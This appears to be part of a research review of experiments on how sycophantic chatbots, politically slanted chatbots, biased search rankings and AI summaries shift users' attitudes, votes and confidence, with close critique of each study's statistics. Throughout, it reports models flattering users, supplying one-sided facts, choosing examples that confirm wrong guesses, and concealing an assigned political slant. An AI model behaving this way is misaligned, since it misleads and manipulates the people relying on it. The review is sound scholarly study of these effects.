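A sycophantic chatbot can offer facts that support the user, and it can also tell them that they are right. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the two by splitting the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that provided facts and versions that only validated or disagreed with the user. The 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

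When the chatbots provided facts, users of the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than users of the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots provided no facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts make attitudes more extreme and that validation makes the chatbot pleasant to use.

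The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. A significant gap with facts and a non-significant gap without them do not prove that the two gaps differ, which would require testing the difference directly. The gap with facts may also combine two effects, with supportive facts making one group's views more extreme and opposing facts making the other's more moderate.

Conversational search is designed to supply facts. If the conclusion is right, even a polite, impersonal answer could entrench a user's view when all its facts come from one side. Warm or flattering language would do little harm to attitudes if the facts were balanced, though it might lead people to return more often.

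### Counting people who changed their minds

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot about a topic affects how people then discuss it with another person. The researchers recruited 83 students through the messaging app Telegram and asked them whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each student stated a view and a reason, then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The reinforcing chatbot always agreed with the student, the opposing one always disagreed, and the balanced one gave an argument on each side.

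The researchers sorted people's stances into support, opposition and no clear stance, and counted anyone whose category changed.

| Chatbot | Participants | Changed stance |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) |

Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant. The paper's summary table also lists the opposing chatbot as significantly ahead of the reinforcing one, but the text reports no significant difference, and the counts give p = 0.056. The result against the balanced chatbot is also fragile, because the counts give p = 0.03 and the researchers did not adjust for three comparisons. They did adjust when analysing people's later conversations, using a threshold of 0.0167. None of the differences in the table would be significant at that threshold.

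It is also unclear how firmly people held these views. A third of the reinforcing group changed stance after a chatbot had agreed with everything they said. The study had no comparison group that skipped the chat, so it can't show how many would have changed their answer anyway. Some may have wanted to look open-minded. The paper calls the chatbot conversation private, but the students were sharing their screens with a research assistant over Zoom.

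The share of people who change sides can be large even when the mean shift is small, and vice versa. Suppose ten people start at 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and six of them drop to 45. Six in ten have changed sides, but the mean shift is only 6 points. If another ten people all drop from 90 to 70, none of them has changed sides, but the mean shift is 20 points. The 59% in this study therefore does not show that its opposing chatbot was more persuasive than the disagreeable chatbot that lowered extremity by 2.28 points.

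The count also misses entrenchment, because a supporter who became a stronger supporter counted as unchanged. All but four students began with a clear stance, so almost every recorded change was a move away from that stance. The reinforcing chatbot could have hardened many people's views without affecting the 33% figure.

In the second part of the experiment, each student discussed the topic with the research assistant, who disagreed with every student at first and then worked toward a consensus. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of rounds, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. Only the difference between the reinforcing and opposing groups was statistically significant. The test treated 502 rounds as independent, although each student contributed about six, so it overstates the certainty of the result. If the effect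 is real, an agreeing chatbot made students more accommodating toward someone who opposed them, though they may just have started saying "I agree" because the chatbot often did.

### A sycophantic model that brought choices together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot can move people away from their initial views. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market, supporting a public policy and sharing money with another person.

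Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. In the sharing task, for example, the options were sending little or nothing and sending a substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to no chat, a chat with a standard model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. Afterward, participants made the decision.

The researchers define polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who lean one way and those who lean the other. Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean toward generosity send $5 on average and the others send $1, a gap of $4. If the averages after a chat are $4.50 and $1.25, the gap has shrunk to $3.25, so the chat has depolarised choices.

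The standard model's responses were clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments overall. In all thirty tasks, it was also more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical.

Even so, it narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat (p < 0.001). If both sides moved equally, each moved about 0.11 standard deviations toward the other. At the 10% significance level, the gap narrowed in ten tasks and widened in one. By chance alone, thirty tests at that level would produce about three significant results, split between the two directions.

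The more sycophantic model was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user. This weakened the chat's depolarising effect (p < 0.001), but participants' choices were not significantly more polarised than without a chat (p = 0.34).

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences to predict how AI use would affect polarisation in these tasks. Most (82.3%) expected an increase, and only 10% expected a decrease at least as large as the one observed. Just 2.4% predicted both that the standard model would depolarise choices and that making it more sycophantic would push them in the opposite direction.

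The model probably reduced polarisation by telling people things they had not considered, even while flattering them. In tasks with a correct answer, the standard model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers found no evidence that the depolarisation came from extra thinking time, irritation with the chatbot, random answers or a lack of room on the scale.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Rathje and colleagues had found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. Both results can be true if people like some validation but tire of too much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and found that their standard model was about as sycophantic as the average one.

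### Why decisions and political attitudes may differ

People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had usually formed their leaning a minute earlier, after reading a short description of an unfamiliar task, so a few sentences from a chatbot could easily contain something they had overlooked. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has probably heard most of what a chatbot can say, and balanced information may change little. This difference would explain why an unprompted model depolarised choices but had no clear effect on gun control attitudes.

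Political attitudes also tie people to parties, friends and family, so changing sides on abortion may feel disloyal in a way that changing one's mind about a stock forecast does not. Many of the decisions also involved real money, which gave people a reason to use good advice, whereas an attitude rating has no practical consequences for the person who gives it.

Depolarisation did not differ significantly between objective and subjective tasks, or between moral and non-moral ones, and the tasks included support for public policy. Familiarity and loyalty therefore seem better explanations than the idea that decisions have right answers and attitudes do not, but neither experiment tested familiarity or loyalty directly.

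In both sets of results, a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to their initial view than a less agreeable one did. The results differ on whether people end up more entrenched than they would have been without a relevant chat.

### How fitting examples raise certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how a chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who weighs evidence perfectly. They use Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

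Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 and thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule is that each number is two more than the last, and the broad rule, which is correct, is that all three numbers are even. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the numbers rise by two in half of the examples produced by the broad rule and in all of those produced by the narrow rule.

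The user suggests the narrow rule, and a sycophantic chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits it. The updated probability of the narrow rule is:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

A second fitting example raises the user's confidence in the wrong rule to 80%, and a third raises it to 89%. The arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly assumed that the chatbot drew its examples from the true rule. The chatbot chose them to fit the suggestion, so they would have looked the same whichever rule was correct. A user who knew this would have stayed at 50%.

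An unbiased chatbot would draw examples from the broad rule. With three examples, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one doesn't rise by two, and one such example rules out the narrow hypothesis.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that sycophantic examples bring a population of such users no nearer to the truth on average. Write p(h) for the current probability of a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the probability of seeing an example d if h is true. After seeing d, the probability of h becomes:

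p(h|d) = p(d|h) p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d) is the sum of p(d|h) p(h) over all hypotheses. Users state each hypothesis with probability p(h), and the chatbot draws an example from the hypothesis they stated, so across all users example d appears with probability p(d). The average updated belief is the sum of p(h|d) p(d) over all possible examples. The two p(d) terms cancel, leaving p(h), the belief that users started with.

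The same thing happens in the numerical example above. Half of the users state the narrow rule and see an example that fits it, so their belief in the narrow rule rises to 67%. The other half state the broad rule. Half of them see an example that happens to rise by two, and their belief in the narrow rule also rises to 67%. The rest see one that doesn't, and their belief drops to 0%. The average belief in the narrow rule is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0, which is still 50%. With an unbiased chatbot, it would have fallen to 33%. But users who keep stating the same hypothesis become more and more certain of it.

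This argument does not require the user to have confirmation bias, because the chatbot selects the examples. UNU's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a related model in which each validation also leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea. In that model too, an ideally rational user can spiral into false confidence.

### The rule-discovery experiment

To test their account, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people the 2-4-6 problem, with "all three numbers must be even" as the true rule. Participants guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they continued until they had made three guesses. The table shows how many had found the rule by their third guess.

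| Chatbot | What it did | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number sequences from a fixed random list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave sequences that broke the participant's suggested rule | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave sequences that fitted the suggested rule | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the task with no special instructions about sequences | 5.9% |

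People who received random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot (p < 0.001). The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic versions. As in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the choice of content seems to have mattered more than praise, since the agreeable group did no worse than the default group.

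More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who dropped out may have been the ones who were stuck. But even if a similar share of the random group had stayed and failed, its success rate would have been about 25%, still four times the default rate.

Contradictory examples helped participants much less than random examples did. Results for the disconfirming and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), although the study could have missed a modest benefit from contradiction. A sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "increases by two" but still fits "increases by equal steps", so a participant can replace one narrow rule with another. A chatbot that chooses examples to contradict the user also gives a selected sample. By the same logic, a search system that always opposes its users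 may teach them less than one that selects documents without regard to their views.

The task makes the danger unusually clear because the correct rule is broader than the one most people first think of, so every example that fits their first guess is misleading. Participants also learned little from the chatbot besides the examples, whereas in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment a sycophantic model could still explain the task or mention a drawback the participant had forgotten.

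### What separates the results

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no chat, and found that the standard model depolarised choices and that extra sycophancy mostly removed this benefit. If they had compared only their two chatbots, they would have concluded that sycophancy polarises choices. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same caution. It studied people's conflicts with others, and in two of its experiments, with 1,604 participants, users of a sycophantic model felt more in the right than users of a non-sycophantic one. Because these experiments had no group without a chat, the difference could mean that agreement hardened people's views, that the other model softened them, or both.

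How people respond to a chatbot's disagreement also depends on the person and on how strongly the chatbot expresses it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from a political stance. Its analysis of the conversations suggests that moderates were easier to convince and that people with extreme views could become entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This analysis was exploratory, so the backlash is a hypothesis to test, not a measured effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most people correctly identified whether a chatbot agreed with them, but they were less accurate when it disagreed, particularly if it shared their party. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone made the disagreement less obvious.

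Agreement sometimes helps, perhaps when the answer gives the user enough new information. A one-sided answer to a familiar political question mostly adds arguments for a view the user already holds. On an unfamiliar decision, even an answer that favours the user's side can include a point that changes their mind. Repeated examples that all fit the same guess add no new information.

Greater confidence is not always a sign of harm. Certainty rose after sycophantic political chats and in the rule-discovery task, where most people were wrong. Confidence also rose by 0.14 standard deviations in Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, but people also became more accurate. To distinguish these cases, experiments need to measure whether people have good reason to be more certain, not only how certain they are.

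## Systems that favour one side of an issue whatever the user thinks

Most of the systems described so far favoured a side that depended on the user's own opinion. Other studies fix the side in advance, so that everyone in a group gets results or answers favouring the same candidate or policy. This research began with ordinary web search, years before chatbots could discuss politics, and has mostly found that people move toward the favoured side.

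### Biased search rankings

In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave that name to the change in people's voting preferences after they use a search engine whose ranking favours one candidate. The paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, reports five experiments with 4,556 people in total.

The first four experiments used the 2010 contest between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott for prime minister of Australia. American participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results. Everyone could open the same pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group got a ranking that favoured neither. Participants then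 voted again. The order affected what people read because they spent most of their time on the first page of results.

Three of these experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people each, and the fourth ran online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 people in India for the fifth, none of whom had yet voted in the 2014 national election, and gave them rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi.

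### How 19 percentage points become 37%

Epstein and Robertson report their results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the slanted groups who choose the favoured candidate before the search, and x' the number who do so afterwards. Then:

VMP = (x' - x) / x

In the online experiment, the two slanted groups had 1,400 people in total. Before the search, 701 of them chose the candidate their ranking favoured, and afterwards 961 did, a shift of 18.6 percentage points. VMP is 37.1% because it is the 260 extra votes as a share of the 701 original ones, not of all 1,400 people. The table shows the same conversion for all five experiments.

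| Experiment | Chose favoured candidate before | After | Shift in points | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 45.6% | 67.6% | 22.1 | 48.4% |
| San Diego 2 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 27.9 | 63.3% |
| San Diego 3 | 44.1% | 60.3% | 16.2 | 36.7% |
| US online | 50.1% | 68.6% | 18.6 | 37.1% |
| India | 33.9% | 37.4% | 3.6 | 10.6% |

The same shift in votes gives a higher VMP when the starting share is lower. A rise from 50 to 55 votes in every 100 is a VMP of 10%, while a rise from 10 to 15 is a VMP of 50%.

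In *Watching the watchers*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Zweig objects that VMP adds up the effects of rankings for different candidates, although a real search engine could favour only one of them at a time. Epstein and Robertson's conclusion describes 37% as the share of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway, and Zweig is right that it is not. But the figure does give the winning margin when two candidates start level. Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a shift of 18.6 points creates a lead of about 37 points. With three candidates, VMP no longer gives the winning margin. In Zweig's invented example, each favoured candidate rises from 200 to 420 votes in a group of 600, which produces a VMP of 110%.

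Zweig also notes that Epstein and Robertson did not use the control group as a baseline, although its members, who saw a neutral ranking, drifted toward Gillard. In the online experiment this drift was 6.3 points. Adjusting for it makes the effects of the two slanted rankings more similar. Gillard gained 24.6 points from the ranking that favoured her, 18.3 more than from the neutral one. Abbott gained only 12.6 points from the ranking that favoured him, but he lost 6.3 with the neutral one, so the difference is 18.9. The average is 18.6 points with or without the adjustment, because the drift raises one candidate's gain as much as it lowers the other's.

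The paper's best-known figures are harder to defend. Its abstract puts the effect at "20% or more", but the vote manipulation power (VMP) in India was 10.6%. In the full Indian sample, 133 people switched to the favoured candidate after the search and 56 switched away, a net gain of 77. Epstein and Robertson reached 19.8% by excluding those 56, arguing that a search company could avoid showing the ranking to people who would react against it. Excluding them leaves only the gains, and since some people change their answers for no particular reason, this method would make even a ranking with no effect look persuasive.

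Epstein has also cited 80% for some demographic groups. This was the VMP for moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, although Zweig attributes it to the Indian experiment. The researchers examined many overlapping groups, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

The evidence for the effect does not depend on these two figures. The third San Diego experiment and the online one used the same kind of ranking and found similar shifts. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports that researchers have since replicated the effect several times, in full or in part.

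### Candidates nobody had heard of

Epstein and Robertson chose an Australian election so that American participants would have no fixed preferences, and participants in the online experiment did rate their familiarity with the candidates at only 1.9 out of 10 on average. This makes the effect of the ranking easy to see, but it also makes the first vote close to a guess. Someone who picks Abbott after reading a short biography and then Gillard after reading several articles has formed an opinion more than changed one. Zweig finds it unsurprising that almost any information sways people on a choice they do not care about.

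The Indian experiment suggests that the shift may be smaller when people know the candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with the three men at between 7.7 and 8.5, and the shift was 3.6 points, about a fifth of that in the US online experiment. Familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference. The Indian voters were also in the middle of a campaign, had three candidates to choose from, and saw rankings compiled by researchers who admitted to a limited understanding of Indian politics. After a local consultant suggested small changes to the rankings, VMP was 12.3%, compared with 9.5% before.

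Within each country, VMP was also higher among people who knew less about the candidates, but the evidence is weak. In the US, it was 38.7% among people who knew little about them and 19.3% among those who said they knew more. In India, the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). Later experiments with chatbots that argue for real candidates during national elections are better evidence of how such systems affect views of well-known politicians.

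### A single answer from a box or a voice

Search engines and voice assistants began giving people one answer instead of a list well before language models became common. Google, for example, introduced answer boxes above its results in 2014. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether such answers also change votes. Their three experiments had 1,736 American participants and again used Australian elections. The researchers wrote all the answers in advance, without using a language model.

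In the first experiment, 421 people used biased search results, some with an answer box above them that favoured the same candidate. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). People who saw the box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25. In both groups, the favoured candidate's ratings hardly changed while the opponent's fell by more than 2 points on a 10-point scale, so the biased material seems to have worked mainly by lowering people's opinion of the opponent.

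The second experiment put biased boxes above balanced results, so only the box could favour a candidate. VMP was 38.6%, a shift of about 19 votes in every 100 if the candidates started level. But participants' impressions of the candidates, trust in them and liking for them did not shift significantly toward the favoured one. The boxes named one person as "the better candidate" and gave little information about either. Many participants may simply have followed the recommendation in a choice that had no consequences for them.

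In the third experiment, 1,138 people used "Dyslexa", an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. They picked one, four or six questions from a list of ten and heard an answer to each. In some groups, the second answer favoured the other candidate to make the slant less obvious.

| Answers heard | VMP, all answers for one candidate | VMP, second answer for the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | Not tested |
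| 4 | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 50.0% |

More answers on the same side produced a larger shift within a session, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* examines repeated exposures. The slanted groups had only about 150 people each, which may be why one contrary answer made no difference in a set of four answers but seemed to matter in a set of six. VMP, the percentage increase in the favoured candidate's supporters, becomes very erratic in smaller groups. It was 300% among eight people who heard four answers and reported noticing bias, so the number of supporters rose either from one to four or from two to eight.

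The two sets of answers were almost identical except for the names. Some participants heard that Scott Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and others heard the reverse. Americans who know nothing else about the two men have a sensible reason to prefer whichever one wants closer ties with their country. The large shifts therefore show that people use what they hear when they have nothing to check it against, not that they are unusually gullible.

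Epstein and colleagues also left out divisive issues such as abortion. A favourable answer about a candidate's position on abortion might have pushed some listeners away from that candidate, making the result harder to interpret. The omission suited their purpose, but it meant they did not test the kind of topic on which people are most likely to resist persuasion.

They estimate what answer boxes could do in a US election with 150 million voters. If 10% were undecided and all saw boxes that favoured the same candidate, a VMP of 39% would shift 0.10 × 0.39 × 0.5 × 150 million, or about 2.9 million votes. This assumes that people respond to well-known American politicians as they did to unknown Australians, and that the shift lasts until they vote. If the shift were 3.6 points, as in India, instead of 19.5 points (half of 39), the same calculation would give about 540,000 votes.

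### Liberal and conservative chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, applied the fixed-side design to conversations with a language model. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without telling them that it might be biased. All three chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a hidden instruction to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would reveal the role.

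Each participant did two tasks with the same kind of chatbot. In the first, they gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after sending the chatbot three to twenty messages about each. One topic was a policy conservatives usually support, either covenant marriage (which requires counselling beforehand and makes divorce harder) or a unilateral foreign policy. The other was a policy liberals usually support, either laws that allow more apartment buildings or the Lacey Act of 1900, which combats illegal trade in wildlife and plants.

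People used the chatbot much like a search engine, and in about 81% of opening messages they simply asked what the topic was. The study is therefore closer to conversational search than its design suggests, although the chatbot retrieved no documents.

The researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately with this model:

Y = β₀ + β₁L + β₂C + ε

Y is the change in opinion, with positive values for shifts in the conservative direction. L is 1 for people who had the liberal chatbot, C is 1 for people who had the conservative one, and each is 0 for everyone else. ε is random variation. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are therefore the differences in average opinion change between each biased chatbot and the neutral one.

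| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Liberal chatbot (β₁) | Conservative chatbot (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | -0.85 (p = 0.02) | 0.98 (p < 0.01) |
| Conservatives | Republicans | -0.79 (p = 0.03) | 0.19 (p = 0.58) |
| Liberals | Democrats | 0.01 (p = 0.98) | 1.44 (p < 0.01) |
| Liberals | Republicans | 0.20 (p = 0.56) | 1.42 (p < 0.01) |

These coefficients come from an ordinal logistic regression, so they are changes in log odds, not points on the opinion scale. A coefficient of 0.98 multiplies the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction by e^0.98, or about 2.7, and one of 1.44 multiplies them by about 4.2.

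In three of the four cases where the chatbot opposed the participants' party, participants moved toward the chatbot's position. A chatbot that shared a participant's politics could also argue against that participant's opinion. One Republican began by supporting apartment zoning because it would help people who could not afford to buy a home, but opposed it after the conservative chatbot raised traffic, crowding and property values.

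The three coefficients close to zero probably have two causes. Republicans already tended to support the conservative topics, so a conservative chatbot could not increase their support much. On the liberal topics, people from both parties became more supportive after using even the neutral chatbot, so the liberal chatbot added little. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans had no guidance from their party on such obscure subjects and could find something to like in them. The Lacey Act, for instance, protects wildlife but also imposes criminal penalties.

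The neutral chatbot's effect on attitudes also matters for interpreting the two largest coefficients. A value of 1.44 means that people who used the conservative chatbot ended up less favourable to the policy than those who used the neutral one. That value alone does not show whether they turned against the policy or just did not become more favourable, as the neutral chatbot's users did.

Many participants had no opinion to change. Depending on their party and the type of topic, between 53% and 75% said they had no prior knowledge of it. When first asked for their view, participants could answer that they did not know enough to say, which counted as the middle of the scale. They did not have that option when asked again, so moving from "don't know" to "agree" counted as a change. When the researchers analysed only people without prior knowledge, the results were mostly similar, except that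 neither chatbot had a significant effect on Republicans' views of the conservative topics.

### Dividing a city's budget

The second task covered more familiar topics. Participants played a mayor who had to divide spare money between schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot, and then made a final decision. The liberal chatbot argued for schools and welfare, and the conservative one for safety and veterans. The table shows how participants changed their budgets after using a chatbot whose politics opposed their own, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

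| Area | Democrats with conservative chatbot (points) | Republicans with liberal chatbot (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | -5.7 (-9.0 to -2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | -2.7 (-4.7 to -0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | -6.6 (-9.3 to -3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | -1.8 (-4.4 to 0.7) |

Compared with their own first proposals, both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget to the areas that the chatbot favoured. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot (four budget areas, two parties and two biased chatbots), 12 showed a significant difference. The four areas are not independent pieces of evidence, because each budget has to add up to 100%.

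The conservative chatbot talked more about security, health and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness and the economy. Their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition, did not differ significantly. This slant resembles that of a search system that selects one side's material, rather than one that argues more aggressively.

Fisher and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that chatbots aligned with a participant's own party produced even stronger shifts. Democrats' views on the conservative topics moved about as much with a liberal chatbot as with a conservative one, and the conservative chatbot produced the largest budget changes among Democrats.

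The researchers also report that recognising the bias did not reduce its effect, but their analysis could have missed a reduction. About 54% of people with a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased, and the researchers added this answer to their model as one extra term. That term only measures whether people who noticed the bias moved further left or right overall. If noticing made people more resistant, those with the liberal chatbot would move less to the left and those with the conservative chatbot less to the right, and the two differences could cancel out. A proper test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each chatbot. The same problem affects their tentative finding that knowing more about AI made people less susceptible to the bias.

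### AI summaries on a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested a format closer to what people now see on Google. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the results on the page, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

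Everything in the summary was therefore also in the search results, which the control group could read. Any effect had to come from which points the summary selected, how prominently it presented them, or people reading them twice. The table shows the difference from the control group on six-point scales.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 toward the summary (p < 0.001) | 0.40 toward the summary (p < 0.001) |
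| Intention to use it | 0.15 (p = 0.15) | 0.35 (p = 0.001) |
| Support for related policy | 0.06 (p = 0.49) | 0.34 (p < 0.001) |

The summaries shifted attitudes by the equivalent of about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (d = 0.25 for summaries of benefits and 0.27 for summaries of harms). Xu and colleagues conclude that the summaries also changed intentions and policy support, based on tests that combined both kinds. When the two kinds were tested separately, only summaries of harms had a significant effect on these outcomes. Direct comparisons between the two were not significant, so the results do not show that summaries of harms work better than summaries of benefits.

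Placement made a modest difference. A summary of harms changed attitudes by 0.26 points more when it appeared at the top of the page than in the middle (p = 0.03). Since the average effect was 0.40, this implies about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. For summaries of benefits, the difference of 0.15 points was not significant, and placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

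People who knew less about a topic responded more strongly to a summary of benefits, but familiarity made no significant difference to how summaries of harms changed attitudes. Among people who trusted AI more, benefit summaries had larger effects on attitudes and intentions, and harm summaries had larger effects on intentions and policy support. The researchers asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so the page may have influenced those answers.

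Xu and colleagues measured attitudes only once, so their results are differences between groups, not changes in individuals. Participants also could not type a question or open a result, and the typical session lasted about four and a half minutes. People who could open the articles might be less influenced by the summary, or might still read only the summary.

### Separating slant from flattery

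*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) describes a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly assigned people to information for or against the policy, and separately to a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. Information slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant separate effect.

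This fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which suggested that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does. In the present study, the researchers varied slant and sycophancy separately, so they could estimate both effects in the same people. The comparison still depends on how strong they made each. They measured slant by comparing opposite extremes, for and against, but measured sycophancy by comparing a flattering tone with a neutral one. Comparing slanted information with balanced information might be fairer. The abstract gives no sample size or effect estimates, so the gap between the two effects could be anywhere from modest to very large.

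People who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both slant and sycophancy. Those who tended to believe that machines are objective were more affected by slanted information. However, people who trusted AI more were less affected by slanted information, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found for search summaries.

### Why the opposing system had no such effect

The opposing system that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2024 did not move people toward its side. Several differences from the fixed-side experiments could explain this, and researchers have tested some of them much more than others.

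Sample size is the least convincing explanation. Xu and colleagues had far more participants and found a shift of 0.38 points, but the confidence interval for the opposing system reached only about +0.09, which rules out a shift that large. Fisher and colleagues found clear effects with only about 50 people for each combination of party and chatbot, fewer than the 75 who used the opposing system.

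Scoring explains a little more of the difference, because a fixed-side system's average shift includes people who already agreed with it. Pooling the 2024 agreeing group's 0.27 with the opposing group's -0.08 in the same way gives an average shift toward the system of about 0.09 points. That is still well below 0.38, and scoring cannot explain why Democrats, analysed separately, moved toward a conservative chatbot.

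The studies also differed in their tasks and outcomes. Sharma and colleagues asked people to write a short essay before rating their attitude again, whereas the mayors in Fisher and colleagues' study were explicitly looking for advice. The second answer-box experiment gives some evidence that the choice of outcome matters, because votes shifted but opinions of the candidates did not. Nobody has tested the same slanted system with and without the essay, or compared an attitude rating with a budget decision on the same issue.

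The slant may have been stronger in some of the later systems. Sharma and colleagues toned theirs down after pilot tests, while Fisher and colleagues told their model to play a political radical. In the voice-assistant experiment, more one-sided answers produced larger shifts, but the experiment did not vary how forcefully each answer argued. None of these studies varied that with a chatbot on a topic that people already cared about.

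Weaker prior views are the most plausible and best-supported explanation. Many Americans have held opinions about universal health care or student debt for years, but few have any about Tony Abbott or the Lacey Act. Shifts were smaller among people who knew the Australian candidates better, among Indian voters, and among people who had heard of ranked-choice voting. This evidence is correlational, and people who know more about a topic also differ in other ways. The budget task fits the explanation only partly, because people have views on schools and policing, though few will have decided in advance how an imaginary city should divide its money. A direct test would randomly assign people to a familiar or an unfamiliar issue, give everyone the same kind of slanted system, and compare each person's ratings before and after.

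## Whether users notice the slant, and what noticing and trust change

The opposing system that Sharma and colleagues tested may have failed to persuade people because they noticed its slant and discounted what they read. This explanation holds only if an opposing slant is easier to notice than an agreeing one and noticing it makes people harder to persuade. There is fairly good evidence for the first condition, but the second is harder to test because researchers cannot control who notices the slant.

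### Four ratings that go by the names of trust and bias

Researchers use the words "trust" and "bias" for at least four different ratings:

- Trust in the system is a person's confidence in the assistant they have just used. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked about it after each conversation.
- Trust in a later article concerns something people read after the session. Sharma and colleagues' "confirmatory trust" compares two such articles, so it does not show whether people trusted the search system itself.
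- General trust in AI covers chatbots as a whole. Xu and colleagues used it to see who responded most to slanted search summaries.
- Perceived bias is the user's own rating of how slanted the system was. Sharma and colleagues measured it, as did Fisher and colleagues in their study of liberal and conservative chatbots.

Users' trust in a system is a poor guide to its accuracy. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of the other two 8.7%. But the human participants rated the accuracy-first version less trustworthy than the unmodified one.

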